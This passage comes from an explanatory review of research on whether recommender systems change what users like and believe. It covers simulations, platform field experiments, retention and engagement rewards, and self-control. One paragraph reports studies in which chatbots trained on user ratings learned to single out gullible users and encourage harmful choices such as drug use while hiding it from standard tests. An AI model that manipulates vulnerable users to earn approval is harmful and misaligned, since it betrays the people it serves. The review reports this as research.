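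The network was less reliable at estimating damage. It gave the unpenalised far-sighted recommender in the table a combined score of 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33. It still ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, so a company could have used it to choose between them, but not to measure how much its users had changed.

To infer preferences from clicks, the network needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The method performed almost as well when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong assumption. Someone must also choose which preference shifts count as safe. Random recommendations stand in for having no recommender, but in Jiang and colleagues' simulation even random recommendations changed the user. And if a good feed introduces someone to a hobby that a random feed would never have shown her, the penalty still applies to that feed. Carroll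 and colleagues accept this, because they intended the penalty to be cautious and expected it to flag some harmless changes.

### Language models as recommenders and as users

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings has a similar incentive to please them by harmful means. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users tell a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and gullible users reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the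 trained and original models. Filtering out harmful conversations during training helped in some settings, but in another the model stopped lying about a failed booking and instead tried to talk the user out of travelling. Most of this behaviour exploits weaknesses that users already had, over one or two turns of conversation, so it is closer to harmful matching than to preference shift. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and misaligned behaviour increased in nine of ten cases.

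Researchers also use language models to play the users of a feed. A language model can read a post and respond to its tone, which an equation with one number per opinion can't do. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys. Each shopper had a profile drawn from real Amazon purchases and picked one item from a recommended list in each of 15 rounds. The researchers retrained the recommender on these choices after every round. Generative recommenders, the same type as Kuaishou's OneRec, generally kept showing shoppers a wider range of products than older designs did. Larger generative recommenders kept more of that range than smaller ones.

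*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) measured opinions directly. Its simulated users wrote posts, read other users' posts and then reported an updated opinion on an 11-step scale from −1 to 1. The study compared a network without recommendations to networks that suggested new connections or showed posts to users outside the author's circle. With recommendations, the spread of opinions and their average distance from neutral were up to 0.12 higher, on measures that run from 0 to 1. Part of this increase may come from how much users read, since recommendations also delivered posts to more readers.

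In both studies, the recommenders followed fixed rules or learned from past choices, and none was rewarded for changing users over the long run. The studies can show how a feed affects simulated users, but they don't test whether a recommender would learn to change them.

Researchers still influence how easily users change when language models simulate them. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tell each model how stubborn to be, and Yang and colleagues keep each shopper's original profile as an anchor when they update it. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) argues that the way researchers write the personas drives the polarisation in such simulations. The design of the feed can have the same effect. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), posts on topics that interest a user rank higher. The paper acknowledges that this choice could itself create echo chambers, so the researchers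 vary the weights and the length of the feed to check.

### Did the researchers build in the answer?

The main criticism of these experiments is that their design produced the result, because researchers made the simulated users easy to change and let recommenders earn more reward by changing them. The researchers partly agree. Krueger and colleagues stress that the shift on their news site happens "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans say that their highly abstract simulation tells us more about whether tampering is possible than about how it would look in practice. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and note that real settings may differ.

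The criticism doesn't make the results trivial. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had only six counts and a reward for clicks, yet it learned to give up clicks for several articles in a row to get more later. It was never told that opposing articles polarise people, or that left and right exist. An engineer could build the same system without thinking about polarisation, so if real users do respond this way, good intentions would not prevent the problem.

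The recommenders also had an easier task than they would on a real platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender chose among three sources and could practise on as many simulated users as it needed. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy, which is not guaranteed for the neural networks used on large platforms. Carroll and colleagues limited their recommender to six kinds of page. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became so unstable that the chatbots were not noticeably more harmful than with horizons of one or two. The simulations are therefore good evidence that an algorithm can learn to increase its reward by changing users in a small simulation, but much weaker evidence that it could do so on a platform with millions of videos.

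Simulated users are also usually passive, and this can decide the result. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) considers someone with opinion x₀ whose feed keeps showing her articles with opinion u₀. If she always clicks, her opinion ends up at

ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀

where η is the weight that her original opinion keeps. Suppose she starts firmly against a proposal, at −1, the feed shows her only articles in favour, at 1, and η is 0.6. She ends up at −0.2, close to neutral. If she clicks less and less often, her opinion returns to −1. She can also keep clicking at a moderate rate and cut back whenever her opinion has moved further than she wants, but for that she has to notice that it has moved.

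## Do real feeds change what people like and believe?

Real feeds change what people see and do, and some experiments have found that they also change political opinions. Most of these changes in opinion are small, and several of the largest experiments found none. Researchers can look up a simulated user's interests, but they have to infer a real person's from surveys and recorded behaviour, so their conclusions depend heavily on the design of the experiment.

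### What would count as evidence?

People choose much of what they see. Someone whose feed is full of angry political posts may follow angry accounts because she was already angry, so comparing her with a calmer user tells us little about the feed's effect. If researchers assign feeds at random, the groups should differ on average only in their feeds. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examined whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder over time for readers to change their preferences, but it had no randomly assigned groups to compare. Any trend in its data could also come from changes in the books on sale or in who was buying them.

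Researchers also need to measure what users like and believe outside the feed, because a user who sees twice as many political posts will probably click on more of them even if her interests haven't changed. And the experiment has to last long enough for a shift to appear, which could take a week for a mood and years for a political identity.

A feed can affect a person in four ways that are easy to confuse:

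- **Exposure:** what the feed shows her.
- **Behaviour:** what she clicks on, watches, shares or follows.
- **Stated attitude:** what she tells a survey.
- **Lasting preference:** what she still values or chooses after the feed has gone back to normal.

The experiments below provide good evidence about exposure and behaviour, some about stated attitudes, and very little about lasting preferences.

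### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Academics and Meta researchers ran a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual ranked feed of a random group of consenting users with a chronological one (newest posts first) for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer uncivil posts. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and *affective polarisation* (hostility towards the opposing party) did not change significantly.

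Other experiments in the series changed different parts of the feed:

- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users.
- Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political ads for six weeks before the election. They drew on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.
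- Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, removed posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. About half of nearly 16,000 users had this filter for three months, and it cut their exposure to those sources by about 70%.

None of these changes had a measurable effect on the attitudes the researchers tracked.

"No measurable effect" means any effect was too small for the experiment to detect. The economist Cunningham (2023) calculated the size of the effects in three of the Facebook experiments, which tested the chronological feed, the reduction in like-minded sources, and the removal of reshared posts. Each change shifted affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations (SD), with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around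 the average. If ratings of the other party on a 100-degree scale have an SD of 20 degrees, 0.03 SD is 0.6 degrees.

### What the election experiments could have missed

The ordinary feed changed while researchers were using it as a comparison. Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election, intended to make posts from untrustworthy sources less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the share of Facebook news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that readers may wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

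Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, and affected only the ranked feed, the gap without them would have been about 22% (0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78). The criticism therefore weakens the finding about exposure without reversing it. It also means the experiment compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that had unusually little untrustworthy content, so we don't know how the two groups' attitudes would have compared in an ordinary month.

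The experiments also made fairly small changes to what people saw. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney commentary by Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, reports that the filter for untrustworthy sources removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day. Most people had little to filter out, since such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, they supplied about 60% of political and social content from pages and groups. These users' attitudes didn't change either, but the estimates for them are less precise.

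Cunningham objects that these experiments may miss most of social media's effect on polarisation, because the average participant answered the survey after about a month and a half, and their friends and family kept their usual feeds. He roughly estimates that the total effect on American polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would measure. A true effect of 0.03 SD in the experiment would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD over 40 years, or about 0.4 SD in 15 years at a steady pace, so these experiments can't rule out that social media caused all of the recent growth.

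Cunningham nonetheless doubts that social media increased polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among groups whose internet use had not increased. Other countries show no consistent rise. This evidence seems a better reason for doubt than the experiments, but it concerns polarisation across a whole country, so feeds could still change some people a great deal.

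### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, for up to five videos in total. For a random half of participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The others got two from each side.

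The recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose a 6 percentage point higher share of liberal videos with the slanted version than with the balanced one, and conservatives chose a 12 point lower share. If people had chosen at random, the gap between the versions would have been about 12 points. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed on the site 7.3 minutes longer with the slanted version. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video stayed 4.9 minutes less with the slanted version.

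Opinions hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, most differences were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, where slanted recommendations shifted conservatives toward the conservative side by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The survey was able to detect persuasion, because the side taken by the first video had a clear effect on moderates. That effect was two or three times the smallest effect the researchers designed the experiments to detect.

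The fourth experiment tested "rabbit holes", in which recommendations become more extreme as a person keeps watching. The researchers had to construct these sequences because the real YouTube recommendations they collected did not become more extreme. Participants couldn't choose their videos, which made the treatment stronger but less realistic. The sequences did not substantially change participants' attitudes either.

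The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a few vulnerable people. The site also used a fixed recommendation rule that responded to the last video but never learned what each participant was likely to watch. The experiments therefore test how people react to slanted recommendations, not how a learning system would affect them.

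### What Twitter's ranking added to the feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited what Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected in February 2023, before the company became X. For each of 806 users, they collected the algorithm's top ten tweets and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

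| Compared with the newest tweets, the algorithm's were | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| Angrier | +0.47 |
| More partisan | +0.24 |
| More hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| More likely to make readers feel better about their own side | +0.08 |
| More likely to make readers feel better about the other side | −0.17 |
| More like what readers said they wanted to see | +0.06 |
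| The same, for political tweets only | −0.18 |

People liked the tweets the algorithm chose slightly better overall, but they liked the political tweets it chose less. In Twitter's own tests, the ranked timeline had made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they wanted the political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The resulting timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. The timeline contained less hostility towards the reader's own group but about as much towards the other. Ranking by what people say they want would fix some problems with ranking by engagement but might make a feed more one-sided.

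The audit measures exposure and immediate reactions. A tweet that makes someone feel worse about Republicans for a minute may not affect how she feels about them next week.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such posts change people's feelings over a longer period. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans who used X installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds without X's cooperation. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. After three days of normal use, the extension changed the treatment groups' feeds for seven days.

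In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91%. A day after the experiment ended, the treatment group felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension inserted about 11 hostile posts a day, and the treatment group felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan feeling.

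The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first effect and from −4.79 to −0.17 for the second, so either effect could be tiny. The two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes it less likely that both results are flukes. Participants also reported about 5 points more anger while scrolling in one experiment and about 5 points less in the other, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody checked whether the warmer or colder feelings lasted beyond a day.

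Hostile posts did not get more engagement than other political posts, and neither treatment had a measurable effect on how much people liked, shared or used X, which is encouraging for a company that wants to show fewer hostile posts. A recommender that maximises engagement would also gain little engagement by showing hostile political posts instead of moderate ones, although both kinds got more engagement than the rest of the feed.

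### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most experiments on feed algorithms take the algorithm away from people who have used it for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, and half of these people were switched to the algorithmic one.

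| Effect in SD | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25% thought the investigations were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift in opinions, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

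The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many from news outlets. People who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative accounts afterwards (11.7% against 8.0%). People who later turn the algorithm off still follow those accounts, so they keep seeing posts from them in the chronological feed. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years.

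The evidence for the explanation is good but incomplete. The researchers had data on followed accounts for fewer than half of the participants. People who had chosen the chronological feed might also be easier to persuade for some unmeasured reason, although the asymmetry remained after adjustments for age, education and other recorded traits. Finally, the results come from X in 2023, under an owner with strong political views, and another platform's algorithm might promote the other side or neither.

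Switching on X's algorithm did not increase hostility to the other party. This is surprising because Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured hostile tweets a few months earlier, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts make people colder toward the other party. One possible reason is that the browser extension in Piccardi's study changed only one kind of post, whereas X's algorithm also added entertainment and removed news. Piccardi's group also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Another possible reason is that effects on current issues appear sooner. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than the few weeks an experiment lasts.

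### Understanding users or exploiting them

A new recommender may get more clicks because it has learned what users like, or because it has become better at exploiting their *bounded rationality*, the limits on attention, time and self-control that lead people to choose things they would not choose on reflection. *Understanding or Manipulation*, a 2024 paper by Zhu, Qin and colleagues, proposes a way to tell these apart. The researchers establish each user's preferences before any recommendations. They then train a recommender, let it interact with the users, and compare the items users chose with their initial preferences.

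Suppose two recommenders each get 60 clicks from 100 recommendations to a user who starts out interested in gardening and jazz. The first gets 50 of its clicks on gardening and jazz, and the second gets only 20. A company that counts clicks would rate them equally, but only the first gets most of its clicks by matching the interests she started with.

Zhu and colleagues tested several standard algorithms this way on synthetic data and on data from real services. A high click rate did not necessarily mean that an algorithm had captured users' initial preferences better, since some algorithms got clicks by prompting users to choose items they had not favoured at first. The training data made a large difference, especially for the more powerful algorithms. These results come from benchmarks rather than a trial on a live feed, so they do not show how much of any company's growth came from matching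 users' initial preferences and how much came from prompting them to make new choices.

This comparison counts a welcome new hobby against the recommender, as does Carroll and colleagues' penalty on preference shifts. Asking users later whether they were glad to have found the hobby would help. The ratings that Milli and colleagues collected are a simple version of this, but they reflect users' preferences after the recommendation.

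### How the results compare with the simulations

X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political content for Democrats, Republicans and independents. For Democrats, the share was 9.3%, compared with 5.4% in their chronological feeds, but their views hardly changed. A general tendency to promote conservative posts explains this pattern better than a strategy of provoking people like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. There, the recommender showed partisans articles from the opposing side, which made them more partisan and more likely to click.

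None of these experiments directly tested whether people click more after becoming more partisan. Engagement rose when Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, but posts in the algorithmic feed also averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 without the algorithm. People may have used X more because the posts were more entertaining, whether or not their opinions changed. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both groups the same feed at the end and comparing their clicks, as Google did when it measured how people learn to ignore ads.

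### Why a null result doesn't rule out slow drift

If a feed moved an attitude by 0.005 SD a month and the change never faded, the shift would be 0.0075 SD after six weeks and 0.6 SD after ten years. An experiment with a margin of error of 0.03 SD would almost certainly miss the six-week shift. Shrinking the margin of error to 0.0075 SD would require about 16 times as many participants, or several hundred thousand in an experiment like the one on like-minded sources.

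Small changes don't have to keep adding up, though. If each month adds 0.005 SD but 5% of the accumulated shift fades, the total levels off at 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1 SD, however long the person uses the feed. Experiments of a few weeks are too short to show whether the shift levels off or keeps growing. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to respond fully to extra ads, and there is no obvious reason why political opinions should settle sooner.

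An experiment that compares two feeds can also miss changes that both cause. If a ranked feed and a chronological feed both made people more partisan at the same rate, the comparison would show no effect. To detect the increase in partisanship, the researchers would need a group that used no feed.

### Why an effect doesn't show that the recommender sought it

X's feed could have shifted opinions as a side effect. If activists' posts get many replies, X's formula will favour them, and some readers may adopt the activists' views, but the posts would score just as highly if nobody's views changed. The experiment cannot rule out that engineers chose the formula's weights for their effect on later engagement, which would have favoured changes in users that increased it.

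The field experiments assigned feeds at random, so they show how the feeds affected people. To find out whether a recommender has learned to change its users, researchers would have to vary its training. They could train one version on immediate responses and another on engagement over the following months, then assign users to them at random. If the second version repeatedly showed people certain posts when others would have drawn more clicks, and later got more engagement from those whose interests had shifted, that would be evidence that it had learned to change them. The researchers would still have to check that it hadn't found interests those users already had.

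## What happens to users' time when engagement is the reward?

Companies can measure the time users spend more easily than users' opinions, and many train their recommenders to increase that time. People may use a feed for longer because it has become better or because it has become harder to put down. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using only the number of minutes spent, so they have turned to models of self-control and to experiments in which people use their phones less.

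### How time enters the reward

The time someone spends on a video app in a day is a product of three numbers:

minutes per day = visits per day × videos per visit × minutes per video

If someone opens the app 4 times, watches 15 videos each time and spends half a minute on each video, she uses the app for 30 minutes. If a recommender raised all three numbers by 10%, she would use it for about 40 minutes.

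Each of these numbers corresponds to part of the reward. Minutes per video count directly, as watch time. *KuaiRand* (2022), which describes a dataset from Kuaishou's app, treats viewing time as an important sign of satisfaction because videos play automatically on the app's most common screen, so there are no clicks to count. Videos per visit count when the reward includes a bonus for continuing, as in DEAR, or when the recommender gets credit for everything a user watches later in the session.

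A recommender can be trained to increase visits per day by rewarding shorter gaps between visits. Companies call this retention, meaning whether and how soon users come back. The gap is the hardest of the three measures to use as a reward, because its length can be measured only hours or days later.

### Training a recommender to bring people back

Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, designed a system called FeedRec for the endless product feed of JD.com, a Chinese online shop. Its reward adds three measures:

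r = clicks + 0.005 × items browsed + 0.005 × β / (days until the next visit)

The constant β scales the last term. Because this term divides by the gap between visits, the recommender gets more reward for bringing frequent visitors back a day sooner than for doing the same with infrequent ones. With β at 1, shortening a gap from 2 days to 1 adds 0.5 to the term, while shortening it from 10 days to 9 adds about 0.01.

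The researchers had 17 days of logs from July 2018. They trained one network to estimate the long-term value of each item and another to imitate customers' behavior, including when customers leave and how many days they stay away. The first network learned from both logged and simulated visits. The researchers then used the last two days of logs to estimate how each policy would have performed.

| Trained on | Clicks per visit | Items browsed per visit | Days until return |
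|---|---|---|---|
| Next-item prediction (NARM, an existing method) | 2.30 | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| Clicks | 2.62 | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| Items browsed | 2.82 | 21.8 | 4.9 |
| Return time | 3.72 | 23.5 | 3.9 |
| All three | 4.03 | 25.6 | 3.9 |

These numbers look too good to be accurate. A recommender that had fully learned to maximise clicks should get more of them than one trained on return times, but here it gets far fewer. The estimated gap between visits for another comparison method is 18.3 days, but the longest gap in the data is 17. No customer used FeedRec in this study, so the table is weak evidence about how much such a reward would change real visits.

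Kuaishou did test a retention system on its users. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, RLUR, which chooses the weights in a sum like X's. Whenever a user requests more videos, eight models predict her responses to each candidate, such as watch time, likes and comments. The policy picks a weight between 0 and 4 for each response, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. Engineers set the weights at X, but in RLUR the weights are the agent's action and can differ for each user and request.

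The policy tries to minimise the discounted sum of the gaps between visits:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

T₁ is the gap after the current visit, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. Cai and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.95 and applied it once per visit. If they had applied it to every request, the gap after a 50-request visit would have counted for 8% of its length at the start of that visit. Discounting once per visit makes the horizon much longer than YouTube's 4 to 10 hours. For someone who opens the app three times a day, a gap five days from now still counts for 46% of its length.

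Return times are also noisy, since people may come back late because of an exam or early because of a football match. RLUR therefore divides each return time by a predicted one. A return after 6 hours counts as 0.5 if the prediction was 12 hours and as 2 if it was 3. Heavy users come back sooner whatever they see, so the researchers trained separate policies for heavy and light users. Although the system was designed for retention, its training objective still rewards longer viewing and more interactions, because these tend to go with quick returns and give faster feedback.

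In the live test, Cai and colleagues randomly split users between RLUR and a standard method of searching for good weights. After 100 days, people with RLUR opened the app 0.45% more often, and 0.2% more people used it each day. That is about one extra visit every three weeks for someone who opens the app ten times a day, and another 200,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Most of the growth came between days 80 and 100, so a one-month test would have missed it. The two groups' systems differed in several ways, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from looking beyond the current visit.

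Cai and colleagues write that retention reflects user satisfaction, which is probably true for people who would delete a disappointing app. But someone who opens the app every ten minutes out of habit also has very short gaps between visits, so she would score very well on RLUR's objective.

### Choosing whom to notify

Notifications reach people who aren't using the app. Facebook used to decide which ones to send by predicting whether a person would click and whether the notification would lead to what the company calls meaningful interactions, then combining the predictions in a weighted score. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook replaced this system with reinforcement learning for some types of notification.

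The old score could be high for someone who would have opened Facebook anyway, such as a user who checks it every hour. For each candidate notification, the new system estimates the long-term value of sending it, Q(send), and of dropping it, Q(drop). It sends the notification only if Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by enough.

| | Chance of a click | Q(send) | Q(drop) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
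| Ana | 60% | 20.1 | 20.0 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 10% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A click predictor would notify Ana, and the new system would notify Ben. For the same reason, the Israeli bookstore's recommender passed over books that customers would buy anyway. The new system therefore interrupts people who would otherwise have stayed away.

The reward for Facebook's notification system counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. The penalty limits the number of notifications, but Facebook decides how large it is. If a notification interrupts a user's dinner, the user's annoyance affects the reward only if it makes them less active later. Facebook also automatically adjusted the sending threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old system's, so the gains came mainly from choosing different notifications rather than sending more.

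In a live test, the new system performed as well as the old one at first, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on its own results. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions but give no figures. They attribute the gradual improvement to the system correcting errors about situations that the old logs didn't cover. There would be a similar rise if users slowly became more responsive to notifications, and the published results aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

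### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops the standard assumption that people's choices show what they want. It models a user with an impulsive self, which takes the next item whenever it is tempting, and a reflective self, which decides whether to continue when it isn't. Only the reflective self's enjoyment counts as the user's welfare. The platform can observe what the user consumes but not which self chose it.

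In an invented example, a feed has a limited number of videos each day that are worth 2 points to the user's reflective self, and the rest are worth nothing. The time she spends on any video would be worth 1 point to her elsewhere. She watches all the worthwhile videos. After that, she continues only while impulse takes over, which happens after each video with probability p, so she watches p/(1 − p) more videos on average.

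| Feed | Worthwhile videos | p | Videos watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 0.5 | 21 | 19 |
| D | 10 | 0.95 | 29 | −9 |

Feed B gets 73% more viewing than feed A because it is more tempting, but the user loses nearly all the welfare she got from A. Feed C gets about as much viewing as B because it offers more that she values, and her welfare is twice what it was with A. A company that switched from A to either B or C would see similar growth in watch time.

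She stays longest on Feed D, but she would be better off not opening it. If her reflective self decides whether to open the app and foresees what will happen, she stays away and the company gets nothing. In this model, whether a user returns can therefore be a better sign of her welfare than how long she stays, which supports rewards like Kuaishou's. The argument fails if she also opens the app on impulse, which a well-timed notification makes more likely.

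### Measuring self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested whether real people behave like this user. Their experiment covered the use of social media, YouTube and web browsers by about 2,000 American smartphone owners. Some participants received payments for reducing their use over three weeks. They cut it by about 56 minutes a day, and their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped. This suggests that app use is partly a habit, meaning that use today makes use tomorrow more likely.

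Other participants could set daily limits on their own future use, but weren't paid to. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. A person with perfect self-control would gain nothing from such a limit, because she could stop without it. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on social media, that is 37 minutes.

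The 31% figure depends more on the model than the experimental results do. It also isn't an estimate of recommenders' effects, because the experiment didn't vary the feed. People might overuse even an app that showed only messages from friends.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day. Participants' reported wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, though they knew less about the news. They continued to use Facebook less after the experiment.

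A much larger experiment found smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who did so for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. People may feel unusually bad on social media just before an election, so the effect could be smaller at other times.

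In *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues blocked all mobile internet on participants' phones for two weeks, but left calls, texts and computers available. Participants improved on all three measures named in the title. Many of the 467 participants did not keep the block in place throughout, even though they had volunteered for it. The block removed maps, shopping and work email as well as social feeds, so the experiment provides little evidence about feeds in particular.

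### Is it addiction?

Economists such as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song use "addiction" for a combination of habit and poor self-control. Clinicians use it for a disorder that seriously disrupts a person's life, and the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses doesn't include social media addiction. Far more people meet the economists' definition than would meet a clinical one.

Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, surveyed 380 American Instagram users. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% reported symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. In a second study, prompting people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it. Anderson and Wood argue that most frequent use is habit, which people can change by turning off notifications or moving an app off the home screen.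 A habit can still take up an hour a day that someone would rather spend on something else, so whether frequent use is called addiction or habit matters more for treating it than for judging engagement as a reward.

Researchers also disagree about how much harm the average user suffers. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing. That is a correlation, not a causal effect, but the effects measured in the deactivation experiments are causal and also small.

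A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a minority. If leaving Facebook improved the wellbeing of 6% of users by one SD and did nothing for the others, the average would be 0.06 SD, the same as if every user had improved by 0.06 SD. We can't tell from the average alone which is closer to the truth. The deactivation experiments also studied adults, while most public worry is about children.

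### When restraint pays

A company can lose total watch time by keeping its users watching for too long each day. In an invented example, a feed keeps a user watching for 60 minutes a day, and she has a 10% chance of quitting for good at the end of each month. If the feed suggests breaks, she watches for 45 minutes a day and the chance falls to 5%. She then stays for an average of 20 months instead of 10, and watches for about 450 hours in total instead of 300.

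A recommender with a short horizon wouldn't learn to suggest breaks. If it discounts future rewards by a factor of γ each month, suggesting breaks is the better policy only when γ is above 0.91. A longer horizon also made it more profitable to show fewer ads.

Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, developed a method for choosing how often to interrupt each user with a break. They model users with equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, treating consumption as the predator and interest as the prey. Consumption uses up interest, and when interest runs low, consumption falls too. A break lets interest recover. The system learns from past behaviour how quickly different users tire and sets their breaks to maximise long-run engagement. In tests on partly synthetic data, this produced more engagement than recommending without breaks. No real users took the breaks,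 so the result supports the method only if people tire and recover roughly as the equations assume.

The breaks serve users only where their interests coincide with the company's. In the invented example, a user with a strong habit might have a 1% chance of quitting each month with or without breaks. The policy would give her none, because they would reduce her use by 15 minutes a day without making her less likely to quit. Yet she may be the user who most wants to cut down. A policy that maximises long-run engagement gives breaks to users who would otherwise leave, and these aren't necessarily the users who regret the time they spend.

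### The lawsuits over compulsive use

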